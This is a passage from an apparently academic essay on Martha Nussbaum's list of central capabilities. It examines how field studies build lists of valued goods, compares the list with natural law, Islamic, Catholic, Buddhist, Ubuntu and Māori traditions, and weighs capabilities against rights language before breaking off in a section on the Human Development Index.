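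The same is true of good conduct, or *khalidwe*, which the Malawian women valued highly. It means behaving virtuously and within social norms, for instance by not stealing, gossiping or practising witchcraft. One woman said that "having good conduct is more important than being healthy". She was talking about how a person should behave, so a capability to behave well would miss her point, because someone could have it and not use it. The women also thought a good wife should take care of her husband, which Nussbaum's list allows but does not include.

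### How the method shapes the list

When researchers read out a list of good things, most people agree with it. The Florence study shows how large this effect can be, because interviewers first let the children name their own opportunities, then asked them to rate each of 14 capabilities and finally to choose the top three.

| Capability | Named without prompting | Rated important or very important | Among the top three |
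|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 89% | 98% | 73% |
| Love and care | 48% | 97% | 52% |
| Leisure | 35% | 98% | 24% |
| Freedom from exploitation | 12% | 99% | 25% |
| Religion and identity | 4% | 82% | 3% |
| Mobility | 4% | 88% | 0% |

Biggeri and colleagues decided beforehand to count a capability as relevant if at least one child named it without help and a majority rated it important. All 14 capabilities passed. Mobility passed even though only four children named it and none of the 104 put it in their top three. So this test can hardly eliminate anything a researcher is likely to propose. Asking for the top three distinguishes better between the items, but it makes children leave out things they may also think every child should have. A good study needs to ask all three questions and report which one produced each figure.

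Adaptive preferences are harder to detect. Clark asked open questions before closed ones partly so that inconsistent answers might reveal them, and he found little evidence of distortion. He thought the struggle against apartheid had given most South Africans clear views about what they valued. But someone who has thoroughly adapted to poverty will say she wants little in response to both kinds of question, so comparing her answers won't reveal the adaptation.

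In a later survey, Clark and Qizilbash tried to get people to think beyond their own circumstances. In 2001 their interviewers asked 941 adults in three parts of South Africa what a typical person could not manage without, and how much of each thing someone needed to "get by" and to "live well". This comes closer than the other studies to asking about Nussbaum's thresholds. The dimensions they used to measure poverty included work, education, health care, housing and clean water. They found that some people set very tough standards for calling anyone poor. We cannot tell from their answers alone whether those people meant the word only for the most desperate, or whether years of hardship had lowered their idea of what everyone needs.

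The women in Malawi had not adapted to everything. They described domestic violence as common and condemned it. They also wanted to earn money independently of their husbands, some of whom forbade them to trade.

Confident speakers can also set the tone of a group discussion, and others may keep quiet. Greco and colleagues chose groups because some women are reluctant to be interviewed alone. Towards the end, the moderator invited each group to agree on what mattered. One participant described a bad life as "being with no husband, divorced, unmarried". Of the 129 women, 118 were married and only four were divorced, so a divorced woman who was happier alone would have had to contradict nearly everyone in the room. Clark preferred individual interviews because power relations can affect small groups.

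Some people cannot get to the meetings where they would be asked. The delegates in Florence complained in their final declaration that Italy had refused visas to children from the regions where child labour was most common. Those who did attend were mostly activists chosen by other children or by organisations to represent them. They had thought about children's rights far more than most people their age, which makes their answers more considered but less typical.

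Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same item. Biggeri and colleagues prepared their 14 categories in advance, drawing on lists by Nussbaum and Robeyns. About 20 children gave answers that seemed to need at least four new categories, but the researchers later fitted those answers into the original 14. They put "national identity", for instance, under religion and identity. This sorting may have been sensible, but it is part of the reason the children's list resembles the philosophers' lists.

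Greco and colleagues created their categories after reading the transcripts, which avoids this problem, but they still had to make other choices. They put birth spacing under physical strength, though the women also valued it because smaller families could feed their children. They also had to translate *ufulu*, a Chichewa word that means both "freedom" and "right". A reader of the English list cannot tell whether a woman who wanted *ufulu* meant something she would enjoy or something other people owed her.

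Even though the Yawuru took part in every stage of their study, their stories lost some of their meaning when they were turned into questions. The story about the cockles led to an indicator about eating bush food and fish in season, and then to a question about whether people had eaten traditional food in the last year. A person who ate plenty of fish could answer yes and still grieve for the cockles. Yap and Yu acknowledge that interviews with other Yawuru might have produced different indicators.

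Because the method strongly affects what ends up on a list, differences between two lists may not reflect differences between cultures. The list from Mchinji has no item for religion, though some women mentioned religious teaching as an obstacle to contraception. The 2024 study, which also covered Malawi, listed faith separately. The two teams may have spoken to women with different beliefs, or they may have asked questions or sorted answers differently. For the same reason, agreement between lists from several countries is stronger evidence of shared values if the researchers did not all start with the same categories.

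### Starting from human rights treaties

Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard, who study social policy in Britain, tried to protect a list from some of these problems. In 2006 and 2007 they worked on a list for the Equalities Review, an inquiry that the British government had commissioned. They proceeded in two stages:

1. They derived a core list from international human rights treaties, including the two main United Nations covenants of 1966.
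2. They used workshops with the general public, and with people at high risk of discrimination or disadvantage, to refine the list and add to it.

The resulting list has ten areas: life, physical security, health, education, standard of living, productive and valued activities, family and social life, participation and influence, identity and self-respect, and legal security. Most of them overlap with Nussbaum's ten. Legal security, which includes fair treatment by the police and courts, is more prominent than on her list, while play and relations with other species have no area of their own.

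Starting with treaties protects people whom a workshop might overlook or dislike, such as prisoners. It also prevents people who have learned to expect little from reducing the core by asking for little. But these advantages depend on limiting what the public can change. If the participants could add to the core but not remove anything from it, their agreement does little to justify it. The justification comes from the treaties, which governments negotiated, and from whatever reasons support them. The design is therefore better for producing a list that a public body can defend than for testing whether ordinary people would have written it.

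### From what people value to what they are owed

Greco and colleagues noticed that their list had much in common with lists from other countries. They took this to suggest that some core aspects of wellbeing are a minimum requirement for "a life of human dignity". The similarity refutes the claim that poor African women care only about food and shelter. But the moderators had asked what made life good, and people can value something highly without thinking it belongs to the minimum.

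People can also want something for themselves without thinking that everyone is entitled to it. A woman in Malawi may want her neighbours to respect her and still see no reason why they should respect a woman they suspect of witchcraft. To find out whether people accept Nussbaum's list, researchers would have to ask whether a government must secure each item for everyone, including people the respondent disapproves of. They would also have to ask about the most disputed clauses. For example, none of the three lists in the table mentions discrimination based on sexual orientation, so their similarity to Nussbaum's list does not show that people would accept her clause against it.

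Even a perfect survey would not settle whether the list is justified. Clark argued that a useful account of wellbeing must have room for soft drinks, alcohol and advertising, because many people value them, but he did not suggest that a government wrongs citizens who lack soft drinks. Greco and colleagues left marriage off their list, though at least one woman had called life without a husband bad. In each case someone had to judge which of the things people value matter enough to count, and for what purpose. Respondents can help by giving reasons. The women who said that frequent births exhaust a mother's body and leave less food for each child gave an argument for reproductive health that anyone can check, and it would be just as strong if only one of them had made it.

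## Do religious and other traditions name the same human goods?

Religious and philosophical traditions have had centuries to work out reasons for what they value, far longer than the hour or two that participants in a study get. Several have drawn up their own lists of human goods. If those lists match Nussbaum's, followers of those traditions may already have reasons to join the overlapping consensus she hopes for. But two authors can use the same word for a good and want to protect it in opposite ways.

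### Natural law and Finnis's seven goods

Natural law is the view that people can discover the basic principles of morality by reason. The theologian Thomas Aquinas, its most influential Christian defender, wrote in the thirteenth century that people naturally seek life, children, the company of others and the truth about God. *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought all human beings have a basic knowledge of natural law and show it by pursuing these goods.

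The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis revived this tradition in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Life includes health, and play means anything people do for its own sake. Finnis defined religion broadly, as concern with ultimate questions about the world and one's place in it, so even the atheist philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre took part in this good to some extent.

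*The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes these goods as the starting points of all practical deliberation. If a student says she reads history to pass an exam, we can ask why she wants to pass, but if she says she wants to know what happened, she needs no further reason. Finnis argued that nobody can consistently deny the value of knowledge, since a sceptic who seriously asserts that knowledge is worthless must think this is worth knowing. Like Nussbaum's self-validating argument, this works for thinking but not for play or beauty. Finnis held that their value is self-evident too.

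The list has also changed. *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, from Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, gives a version by Finnis and his colleagues that adds skilled work and marriage and replaces religion with "harmony with God."

### The objectives of Islamic law

The Persian jurist and theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, wrote that Islamic law has five objectives: to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Because the Qur'an and the reports of what Muhammad said and did don't cover every case, jurists sometimes had to consider what would benefit people. Ceolin (2023), in *Natural Law and the Šarīʿah*, argues that al-Ghazali devised the objectives to limit such reasoning, so that it would not threaten orthodox views of God's will. The translation in Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia* supports this reading, since al-Ghazali says that by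 "welfare" he means protecting the law's objectives, which may differ from what people want.

Al-Ghazali illustrated each objective with a punishment. The law protects life by punishing murder, intellect by punishing people who drink alcohol, lineage by punishing sex outside marriage, and property by punishing theft. It protects religion by executing unbelievers who lead others astray and punishing heretics who preach. He added that every religion or law meant to benefit people must protect the five, and that all of them therefore forbid unbelief, murder, fornication, theft and drinking. So he, too, claimed that his list was universal. He was wrong about drinking, since Jews and Christians use wine in worship.

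Modern Muslim economists have turned the five objectives into goals for development. Chapra (2008), in *The Islamic Vision of Development in the Light of Maqasid al-Shariah*, argues that safeguarding them has to include enriching them, because a society that stops improving will eventually decline. He calls the objective of life the human self and derives fourteen needs from it, including dignity, justice, freedom, education, employment and good government. He relies on a legal maxim that whatever people need to fulfil an obligation is itself obligatory. For example, if people cannot live with dignity without schools, their society must provide schools.

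Chapra's fourteen needs are much closer to Nussbaum's list than al-Ghazali's punishments are. Chapra bases human dignity on the Qur'an, which says God honoured mankind and made people his deputies on earth, and he rejects the Christian doctrine of original sin as an insult to that dignity. A Christian who believes in original sin could still agree with him that everyone needs education, as an overlapping consensus allows. But Chapra wrote partly in response to modern debates about development, so his list is better evidence that Muslims can support such goals today than that medieval jurists had the same goals.

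### Catholic and Buddhist teaching

In *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Pope Paul VI set out what Catholics call integral human development. He wrote that development must benefit every person and the whole person, including their spiritual life. He described a progression that begins with escaping poverty and oppression, continues through knowledge, culture and respect for other people's dignity, and ends with faith in God and unity in love. He considered a lack of education as serious as a lack of food.

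In an early Buddhist text, the *Dighajanu Sutta*, a layman with a family asks the Buddha how people like him can be happy in this life and the next. For this life, the Buddha recommends working hard, looking after what one earns, keeping good friends and living within one's means. For the next, he recommends faith, virtue, generosity and wisdom. Virtue means keeping five precepts against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and taking intoxicants. One text can't represent all of Buddhism, but this one shows that the Buddha's advice to lay people was not only about renouncing the world.

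The table gives the nearest match for each central capability. The last row separates freedom of worship from the fourth capability because the other lists include religion as a separate item.

| Central capability | Finnis | Al-Ghazali | Paul VI | *Dighajanu Sutta* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life | Life | Life | Escape from hunger | Not killing |
| 2. Bodily health | Life | Life | Food and health | Nothing directly |
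| 3. Bodily integrity | Life, in part | Life, in part | Freedom from oppression | Avoiding sexual misconduct |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge; aesthetic experience | Intellect | Education and culture | Wisdom, in part |
| 5. Emotions | Sociability, in part | Nothing directly | Love and friendship | Nothing directly |
| 6. Practical reason | Practical reasonableness | Intellect, in part | Responsibility for one's own development | Wisdom, in part |
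| 7. Affiliation | Sociability | Lineage, in part | Solidarity; respect for dignity | Good friends; generosity |
| 8. Other species | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Not killing animals |
| 9. Play | Play | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10. Control over one's environment | Nothing directly | Property | Secure work | Earning and keeping wealth |
| Freedom of worship | Religion | Religion | Faith | Faith |

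Life, thought and some kind of relationship with other people appear in every column. Play and other species are the weakest items, as in most of the field studies. Traditions can change, however. Paul VI wrote that creation exists for human beings, but in 2015 Pope Francis wrote that other creatures have a value of their own.

Al-Ghazali and the Buddha also both forbid intoxicants, partly to keep the mind clear, whereas Nussbaum leaves most questions about drugs to ordinary politics. Four of the five Buddhist precepts resemble four of the crimes that al-Ghazali thought every religion forbids. So his claim to universality holds up fairly well in this case, but only as a claim about what people must not do rather than what they should be free to do.

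### What the table hides

Every list includes some form of religion, but its meaning differs among them. Nussbaum protects only the freedom to worship. Finnis defines this good as actually thinking about ultimate questions and living by the answers. Paul VI places faith above everything else. Chapra would not accept Finnis's broad definition, since he says Islam must reject Sartre's philosophy.

The difference affects what researchers measure. *The SAMI-SD Model* describes an Islamic index called CIBEST, which measures spiritual poverty with questionnaires about how religious a household is. A family that lives next to a mosque but never prays could count as spiritually poor on this index, but not by Nussbaum's standard, because its members could pray if they wanted to.

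Nussbaum can argue that governments should leave religious practice to believers, as the Catholic Church has accepted since 1965. But al-Ghazali wanted rulers to protect religion by executing some unbelievers, which freedom of worship forbids. His text and Nussbaum's list therefore both cover religion but contradict each other on how governments should treat it.

Al-Ghazali's punishments for sex outside marriage protect lineage by restricting a choice that Nussbaum's list protects under bodily integrity. The Nigerian court that sentenced Amina Lawal to death was enforcing such a punishment.

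Traditions also tend to speak of duties and virtues where Nussbaum speaks of opportunities. *Towards a Maqasid al-Shariah based Development Index* describes Islamic law as a set of dos and don'ts from which scholars inferred the five objectives. *Maqasid al-Shari`ah*, an essay on the website of the Islamic scholar Akram Nadwi, lists commands such as prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, and describes the preservation of religion as one effect of obeying them. Paul VI likewise thought people had a duty to develop themselves, because God calls each of them to do so.

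Some duties translate easily into capabilities. If everyone has a duty not to kill, everyone's life is safer. A duty to give to the poor helps them eat, though the translation omits what giving does for the giver. A duty to pray hardly translates at all, because being free to pray does not fulfill it.

Some of the lists also rank their items. Ghazanfar and Islahi write in *Economic Thought of Al-Ghazali* that al-Ghazali distinguished necessities from comforts and luxuries, and classed the five objectives as necessities. He named religion first, though Chapra points out that other jurists used a different order and that al-Razi, a century later, began with the human self. Neither order settles every case. A starving Muslim may eat pork, so life can take priority over a religious rule, but jurists also expected Muslims to risk their lives defending the faith.

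Al-Ghazali allowed an army to kill Muslim captives whom an enemy was using as a shield, if this was the only way to save the whole Muslim community. He did not allow passengers on a sinking boat to throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the passengers were not the whole community. Nussbaum would find it hard to justify killing the captives, because she refuses to treat any person as a mere means to other people's ends.

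Finnis is closer to Nussbaum on this point. He thought that no basic good ranks above the others, though each can seem the most important to someone concentrating on it, as life does to someone drowning. He also held that nobody may deliberately attack one basic good for the sake of another. But he applied this rule to everyone's private choices, including those about contraception, whereas Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs is meant for governments.

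### Ubuntu

All of these lists treat relationships as one good among several. Ubuntu, a southern African ethic whose name means "humanness", puts relationships first. People often express it in the saying "A person is a person through other persons." In *Reframing Development*, Ogonegbu and Ogelenya (2025) present African communitarian ethics as a corrective to the individualism that critics find in the capabilities approach.

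Hoffmann and Metz (2017), in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?*, think the usual charge of individualism is unfair to Sen, who asks people to test their values in discussion with others. Their own objection is that every important capability is partly an ability to care for other people and take part in their lives, whereas Nussbaum lists affiliation separately from goods such as bodily health. They cite an elder who told one of them, at a public gathering about ubuntu in South Africa in 2007, that she hated being poor because she could not share with others.

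Hoffmann and Metz test this idea on water, which seems to be a purely physical need. Parents without a tap have to watch their children go thirsty. If they queue for hours at a tap that serves several hundred people, they have less time to play with their children or help them with homework. Hoffmann and Metz accept that the parents need water for their own bodies too, but thirst is only part of what the parents suffer.

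A lack of water can also result from a bad relationship. If a state could supply water to a poor district but chooses not to, it treats the people there as separate and inferior. Hoffmann and Metz call this an injustice, and think it is much worse than when a state is unable to help. South Africa's apartheid government diverted water away from the "homelands" it had assigned to Black people, and many large white-owned farms still benefit. Hoffmann and Metz argue that the farmers who benefit do not fully have the capability to get water, however much they use, because they have it at other people's expense.

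Nussbaum can accept much of this. She says that affiliation should shape how a society provides everything else on her list, so a government that fed people while humiliating them would still fail them. She could also use the elder's remark to set a higher threshold. If people must be able to feed a guest to take part as equals, an income that feeds only the household is too low. Adam Smith similarly thought a person needed decent clothes to appear in public.

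She would have more difficulty with the claim about the farmers, because in her view they have enough water and the injustice is that other people don't. Her description seems clearer, since if statisticians lowered a farmer's score for water because of how he got it, nobody could tell from the score whether he had enough water. Hoffmann and Metz also recommend comparing capabilities by race, caste, class and gender, which would reveal the injustice without changing what "access to water" means. In the United States in 2014, for instance, the median white household had thirteen times the wealth of the median Black household, which a measure of inequality among all households would not show.

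Their account is one philosophical version of ubuntu. They give little attention to ancestors, whom many adherents consider essential, and do not ask how many Africans hold these beliefs. They also reject interpretations in which only groups have basic rights. The capability of affiliation may therefore cover much of their version of ubuntu partly because they chose a version that already gives each individual dignity.

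### Māori philosophy

In Māori philosophy, people are kin to rivers, mountains and forests through *whakapapa*, or genealogy, which has both physical and spiritual dimensions. Māori value nature on this basis, and the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene argued in 2016 that the capability approach cannot yet include this way of valuing it. Neither Sen, who values nature in light of human agency, nor Nussbaum, who values it in light of dignity, starts from kinship.

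The Whanganui tribes of New Zealand have a saying, "I am the river, and the river is me." In 2017 Parliament recognised the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person. Two guardians act for it, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government.

Suppose a power company wanted to drain the river and offered the tribes a cleaner one nearby with better fishing. The tribes could still live with concern for animals, plants and nature, so the exchange might not be a loss under the eighth capability. But if the river is an ancestor, another river can't replace it, just as someone else's grandmother can't replace yours. The Yawuru might say something similar about their country.

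Nussbaum could reply that draining the river would damage the tribes' worship and their life together, which other items on her list protect. She has also extended her theory to animals, so the deaths of the river's eels would matter. These are good reasons to refuse the company. But on her account, draining the river wrongs people and eels, whereas the tribes would say it also wrongs the river. Her list also omits the duties kin owe one another. In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, Watene describes the emphasis Indigenous philosophies place on repairing relationships and extends it to justice between generations.

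A government can protect the river without asking every citizen to regard it as an ancestor. Other New Zealanders may support the 2017 law because the Crown took control of the river without the tribes' consent. Their agreement would be the kind of overlapping consensus Nussbaum wants, but nothing on her list requires a country to give a river legal standing. Watene concluded that the capability approach helps make room for conversations between cultures but cannot express everything that Māori would bring to them.

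### Comparing many lists

In 2002 Alkire used Finnis's approach to compare lists from poverty research, psychology, moral philosophy and other fields. The approach is to keep asking people why they do what they do until they give a reason that needs no further reason. Suppose a woman in Pakistan raises a goat to sell so that she can buy schoolbooks for her daughter. The questions end with knowledge if she values learning for its own sake, but they continue, perhaps to family life, if she wants her daughter educated only so that the girl will marry well.

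Alkire calls these final reasons dimensions of human development. She doesn't rank them, and she leaves it to the people concerned to discuss what each one means in their own lives. She also says no single set of dimensions will suit every purpose. Used this way, the dimensions help researchers remember to ask about goods they might otherwise overlook, such as beauty.

Lists from many places fit under the same headings, which makes it hard to argue that only Westerners care about life, knowledge or friendship, but the headings are so general that almost any list would fit, much as all fourteen capabilities passed the test in the Florence study. The lists are also not fully independent. Aquinas, Finnis and Nussbaum all drew on Aristotle, and al-Ghazali had studied Aristotle's Muslim followers closely. The Buddhist list is better evidence because it does not draw on Aristotle. Learned men composed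 or handed down most of the older texts, so we can learn little from them about what women in the same traditions wanted.

Finnis cited anthropologists who had found that every society restricts killing and values friendship, but he denied that such agreement could show that life, friendship or anything else is good.

Similar headings are also a poor guide to how people will settle a dispute. At the 1993 trial over Colorado's amendment, Finnis testified for the state and Nussbaum testified against it. Both their lists included practical reason and close relationships with other people. But Finnis argued that sex between two men or two women could not contribute to any real good they shared, whatever the couple felt. When he and his colleagues added marriage to the basic goods, they meant only the union of a man and a woman.

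## Is "capability" easier to accept across cultures than "rights"?

Governments, courts and campaigners usually speak of human rights, not capabilities, when they discuss what societies owe their members. Nussbaum does not object to this, and in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007) she calls her approach "a species of a human rights approach". But she thinks "capability" is the clearer word and that people outside the West have less reason to distrust it. If she is right, the same list might win wider acceptance when its defenders call the items capabilities.

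### What people mean by a right

Two people can both say that every child has a right to education and hardly notice how much they disagree. As Nussbaum points out, one may think people have rights because they can reason, and the other because they can feel pain or are alive. They may disagree about whether rights exist before any law creates them, and whether groups can hold them as well as individuals. They may disagree about who has to provide the education, and whether the child has a right to money for school, a place in a classroom or some level of learning.

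Nussbaum says the capabilities approach takes clear positions on these questions. It does on some of them, since she holds that individuals have the entitlements and that these are entitlements to capabilities. She is less clear about duties. In 2007 she proposed to start from what everyone is entitled to and "work back" to how nations, companies, charities and individuals should share the duties, which leaves most of that division undecided.

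Capability theorists also disagree about whether rights are goals or side-constraints, which is one of the questions she says the word "right" obscures. A side-constraint limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. Suppose the police could save two hostages from torture by torturing one prisoner. If freedom from torture is only a goal, they have a reason to do it, but if it is a side-constraint, they must not.

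The American libertarian Robert Nozick treated property rights as side-constraints, so he thought a state could not tax the rich to help the poor. Sen objected that such rules could allow a famine, and concluded that we should treat rights as goals. In *Capabilities and Human Rights*, Nussbaum (1997) replied that the famine shows only that Nozick chose the wrong rights. She wants governments to treat her ten capabilities much like side-constraints. Sen and Nussbaum both speak of capabilities, but using that word did not help them agree on whether such claims are goals or constraints any more than using "rights" would have.

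Her other complaint is that human rights have a bad reputation in some countries. LibreTexts' *Capabilities and human rights* reports that people there associate them with colonial rule and see them as a tool of Western domination, which makes it harder for local campaigners to argue for them. Nussbaum, like Sen, thinks this view gets the history wrong, because the ideas behind rights have roots in many traditions. But she would rather avoid the argument by talking about capabilities. "Ideas of activity and ability are everywhere", she writes, and people in every culture ask what they are able to do.

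### Rights on paper

Nussbaum also thinks capabilities show what it takes to secure a right. If a government systematically keeps its citizens from learning about other religions, they do not really have religious liberty, even if no law tells them what to believe. The same applies to material rights. In a passage published by the Carnegie Council, she considers giving a woman money to build a shelter. The money does little for her if she is too ill to build or custom lets her male relatives take it.

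She illustrates the point by contrasting two constitutions. The American one mostly limits what the government may do. The First Amendment forbids Congress to restrict speech, and the Fourteenth forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. This wording encourages the view that a government has secured people's rights if it leaves them alone. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require the state to protect a four-year-old boy from his father. County officials had received repeated reports of abuse before the father beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

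The Indian Constitution says that "all citizens shall have the right" to speak, assemble and form unions. According to Nussbaum, people have usually taken this to mean that these rights protect citizens against private individuals as well as the state. The constitution also allows special measures for women and the lower castes, and later amendments reserved a third of the seats on village councils for women. Nussbaum thinks every country should understand its citizens' entitlements this way.

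The choice between "capability" and "rights" may matter less than it seems. Article 21 of the Indian Constitution is as negative as anything in the American one, since it forbids the state to take away anyone's life or liberty except by lawful procedure. Yet campaigners relied on it in the case that led the Supreme Court to order midday meals in government schools. Nussbaum wrote in 1997 that India's constitution is full of guarantees the state does not back up. Nussbaum (2009) argued that American constitutional law once included significant elements of the capabilities approach and later retreated from them. Both examples support her view that a right on paper is not enough. But the Indian judges ordered the meals in the language of rights, so governments and courts can act on her view without changing their vocabulary.

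Some Westerners find "capability" harder to accept than "right". A review of *Creating Capabilities* in Public Discourse complained that Nussbaum shows no awareness that "not everyone is a welfare-state liberal" and ignores libertarians such as Nozick. This is unfair to her work as a whole, since she criticised Nozick at length in 1997. Still, a libertarian can accept a right to free speech that only bans censorship, but object if it also requires taxpayers to fund schools so that everyone can take part in debate.

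### Why Nussbaum keeps the word "rights"

Nussbaum thinks that rights language still has four uses:

1. It expresses an urgent and justified claim, which a person has whatever her government or society has done about it.
2. It emphasises importance. A list of "fundamental rights" sounds much weightier than a list of things people ought to be able to do.
3. It emphasises choice, because someone with a right may decide whether to use it.
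4. It records what people already agree on while they continue to argue about the details.

Her own list can do some of this, because she calls the capabilities entitlements and leaves people free not to use them. The fourth use is harder to reconcile with her complaint that rights language creates an illusion of agreement. That vagueness misleads philosophers, but it can help diplomats, as it helped the framers of the Universal Declaration. If "capability" is more precise, people may find more in it to disagree about.

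Cruft (2022), in *Why Human Rights?*, points out that rights also imply duties, and that those duties are owed to a particular person. If a hospital turns a patient away because of her caste, she can say that the hospital has wronged her, and not only that the country has too little health care. Cruft thinks this makes rights especially suitable for protecting people from exclusion and oppression.

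### Opportunity and process

Sen thinks human rights and capabilities go well together as long as nobody tries to fit either one entirely inside the other. His reason is that freedom has two aspects. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person is actually able to do, and the process aspect concerns whether she decides for herself and whether others treat her fairly. Capabilities describe opportunities well but don't adequately cover processes.

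Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, they violate both the process aspect of her freedom, because they have made the decision for her, and the opportunity aspect, because she cannot do what she wanted. If they order her to go out, she does exactly what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom, mainly in its process aspect. If they make her stay in and polish other people's shoes, she also loses a substantial opportunity.

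Someone could reply that when the authorities order Natasha out, she loses the capability to stay at home. Sen accepts that an account of opportunities can include having options and choosing freely, so this example alone does not prove that rights go beyond capabilities.

Sen's example about medical care is stronger. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care. A health service that aimed only to equalise people's capability to live long could therefore give men more care than women for the same illnesses. He thinks this would be unfair to women even though it would make capabilities more equal.

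Nussbaum's approach does not recommend such a policy, because her thresholds do not require equal lifespans and her list forbids discrimination by sex. But it is doubtful that this protection is a capability. LibreTexts reports Barclay's argument that it cannot be one because people do not choose whether others discriminate against them. LibreTexts replies that being free from discrimination is a functioning. If so, the government has to guarantee the functioning itself, as Nussbaum accepts for respectful treatment.

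Trials show the difference more clearly, because a court that convicts a man without a fair trial violates his rights even if he is guilty and a fair one would also have convicted him. The table lists the six families of rights that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* finds in the Universal Declaration, with the nearest match for each on Nussbaum's list.

| Rights in the Universal Declaration | Nearest match on Nussbaum's list |
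|---|---|
| Security from murder and torture | Life; bodily integrity |
| Due process, including fair trials | Only freedom from unwarranted searches |
| Freedom of belief, speech, association and movement | Thought; practical reason; affiliation; bodily integrity |
| Political participation | Control over one's environment |
| Equality and protection from discrimination | Affiliation |
| Work, education, health care and an adequate standard of living | Bodily health; thought; control over one's environment |

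Nussbaum could add fair trials to her list. Sen's simpler solution is to keep both capabilities and rights, and to use rights for questions of fair treatment.

### Is "capability" neutral?

People everywhere may ask what they are able to do, but their answers differ. A father who expects his daughter to marry at sixteen can say that she is able to cook, run a household and raise children, and that this is all she needs. He accepts the idea of ability but rejects much of Nussbaum's list. The question is easy to accept because it leaves open which abilities matter and who should have them, which is where cultures disagree.

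Kao also thinks the advantage of capabilities over rights may be smaller than Nussbaum believes. People who object to universal norms would probably object to both. Those who object to particular human rights might find even more to dislike in a list that also covers animals and nature.

The list also uses the language of rights, which it is supposed to avoid. It includes "the right of political participation", property rights and the right to seek employment, and its clause about searches resembles the Fourth Amendment to the American Constitution. Nussbaum explained in 1997 that she had added such language partly to connect the list with human rights treaties, and partly to stress its links with liberal theories at a time when many people were turning against the Enlightenment. This would do little to reassure someone who distrusts rights because they come from the Enlightenment.

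Translation can erase the difference between the two words. The women in Malawi used *ufulu* for both "freedom" and "right", so a campaigner who switched from one idea to the other might still use the same word. In Japanese, writers usually translate Sen's term as *senzai nōryoku*, or "latent ability", which suggests something inside the person and leaves out the laws, roads and customs that also determine what she can do. But people can get used to a foreign idea if they find it useful. "Right" was once just as hard to translate. The Chinese word *quanli* took on this meaning in the 1860s, through a translation of an American book on international law, and Chinese lawyers now use it against their own government.

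There is little direct evidence of how people outside the West respond to the word "capability". One small sign is that Singapore's Civil Service College published *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, which includes her view that people with enough money may still lack political rights and liberties. That is notable for a government college in Lee Kuan Yew's country, but publishing an interview does not commit the government to anything. Many governments also publish capability statistics, but they can do so without accepting that citizens are entitled to all ten capabilities.

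There is much more evidence about rights than about capability. Every member of the United Nations has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties. African governments adopted their own charter in 1981, which gives rights to peoples as well as individuals and lists individuals' duties to their families and communities. They evidently thought they could adapt the language of rights to their own values. Governments may sign treaties insincerely, but people also use rights against those in power, as the Nigerian organisations that defended Amina Lawal did. Nussbaum (2011) acknowledges in *Capabilities, Entitlements, Rights* that human rights have won support worldwide and can mobilise political action. Suspicion of the word "rights" is therefore a problem in some places, but not a general reason to replace it.

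### Treaties, courts and movements

*Rights, Not Charity!* (Slotte, 2020) compares Nussbaum's work with that of the American philosopher James Nickel, who thinks rights have practical advantages over goals and charity. A legal right is binding and fairly definite, and it usually specifies who must do what. If accessibility is only a goal, a city can build ramps wherever they help the most people, and a donor can decide how much to give and when to stop. But if a disabled woman has a legal right to enter her local library, she can insist that the city make this possible.

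Nussbaum regards her capabilities as binding, like rights, but a person cannot take a government to court for failing to provide one unless the law already recognises it. Some human rights can also be hard to enforce. The United Nations covenant on economic and social rights asks governments to achieve those rights "progressively", as far as their resources allow, so a citizen of a poor country may find it hard to prove that her government has broken its promise.

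LibreTexts adds that human rights treaties have a political legitimacy that capability theories lack, because many people from around the world helped draft the treaties, whereas most readers associate capabilities with Sen and Nussbaum. Campaigners who already get results by appealing to rights would also have to learn a new vocabulary if they switched to capabilities, with no obvious benefit. LibreTexts concludes that capabilities can complement the human rights framework but never replace it.

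One way to combine capabilities and rights is to treat certain rights as rights to capabilities. If people have a human right to some basic capabilities, and poverty means lacking them, then poverty can violate human rights. Villagers without a clinic could then demand one from their government as a right, instead of waiting for a donor. *Poverty and Human Rights*, a paper on development policy, similarly uses Sen's approach to connect poverty with human rights.

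Polly Vizard, who helped draw up the British list based on treaties, starts from rights instead. *Specifying and justifying a basic capability set* (2007) proposes that international human rights standards should help determine which capabilities are basic, why they matter, and what governments and international organisations must do about them. This would give a list more political authority than one philosopher could, and it would fill the gap on fair trials. But such a list would lose the advantage Nussbaum claims for capabilities, because anyone who rejects the treaties as Western would have the same reason to reject the list.

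## What does worldwide use of capability measures show?

Governments that distrust human rights treaties still publish figures on their citizens' life expectancy and schooling. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used such figures to rank countries since 1990, and several dozen governments now measure poverty with a method that capability theorists designed. This looks like evidence that people everywhere accept at least part of Nussbaum's list, but its strength depends on what the measures contain and why governments use them.

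### A rival to national income

Mahbub ul Haq, an economist and former finance minister of Pakistan, directed the team behind UNDP's *Human Development Report 1990*, and Sen was one of its consultants. They disagreed about whether to give each country a single score. Sen thought one number could not represent anything as complex as human development. Haq thought people would go on judging countries by gross national product (GNP) until they had an equally simple alternative. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) quotes him asking for a measure with "the same level of vulgarity as GNP" that was "not as blind to social aspects of human lives".

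Sen changed his mind when he saw newspapers worldwide covering the report. Sen (2000) later remarked that new ideas often wait decades for recognition, but that this one won it very quickly. Still, he never thought the index was subtle. Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only* notes that he was still calling it "crude" in 1999, the year he and the economist Sudhir Anand revised it.

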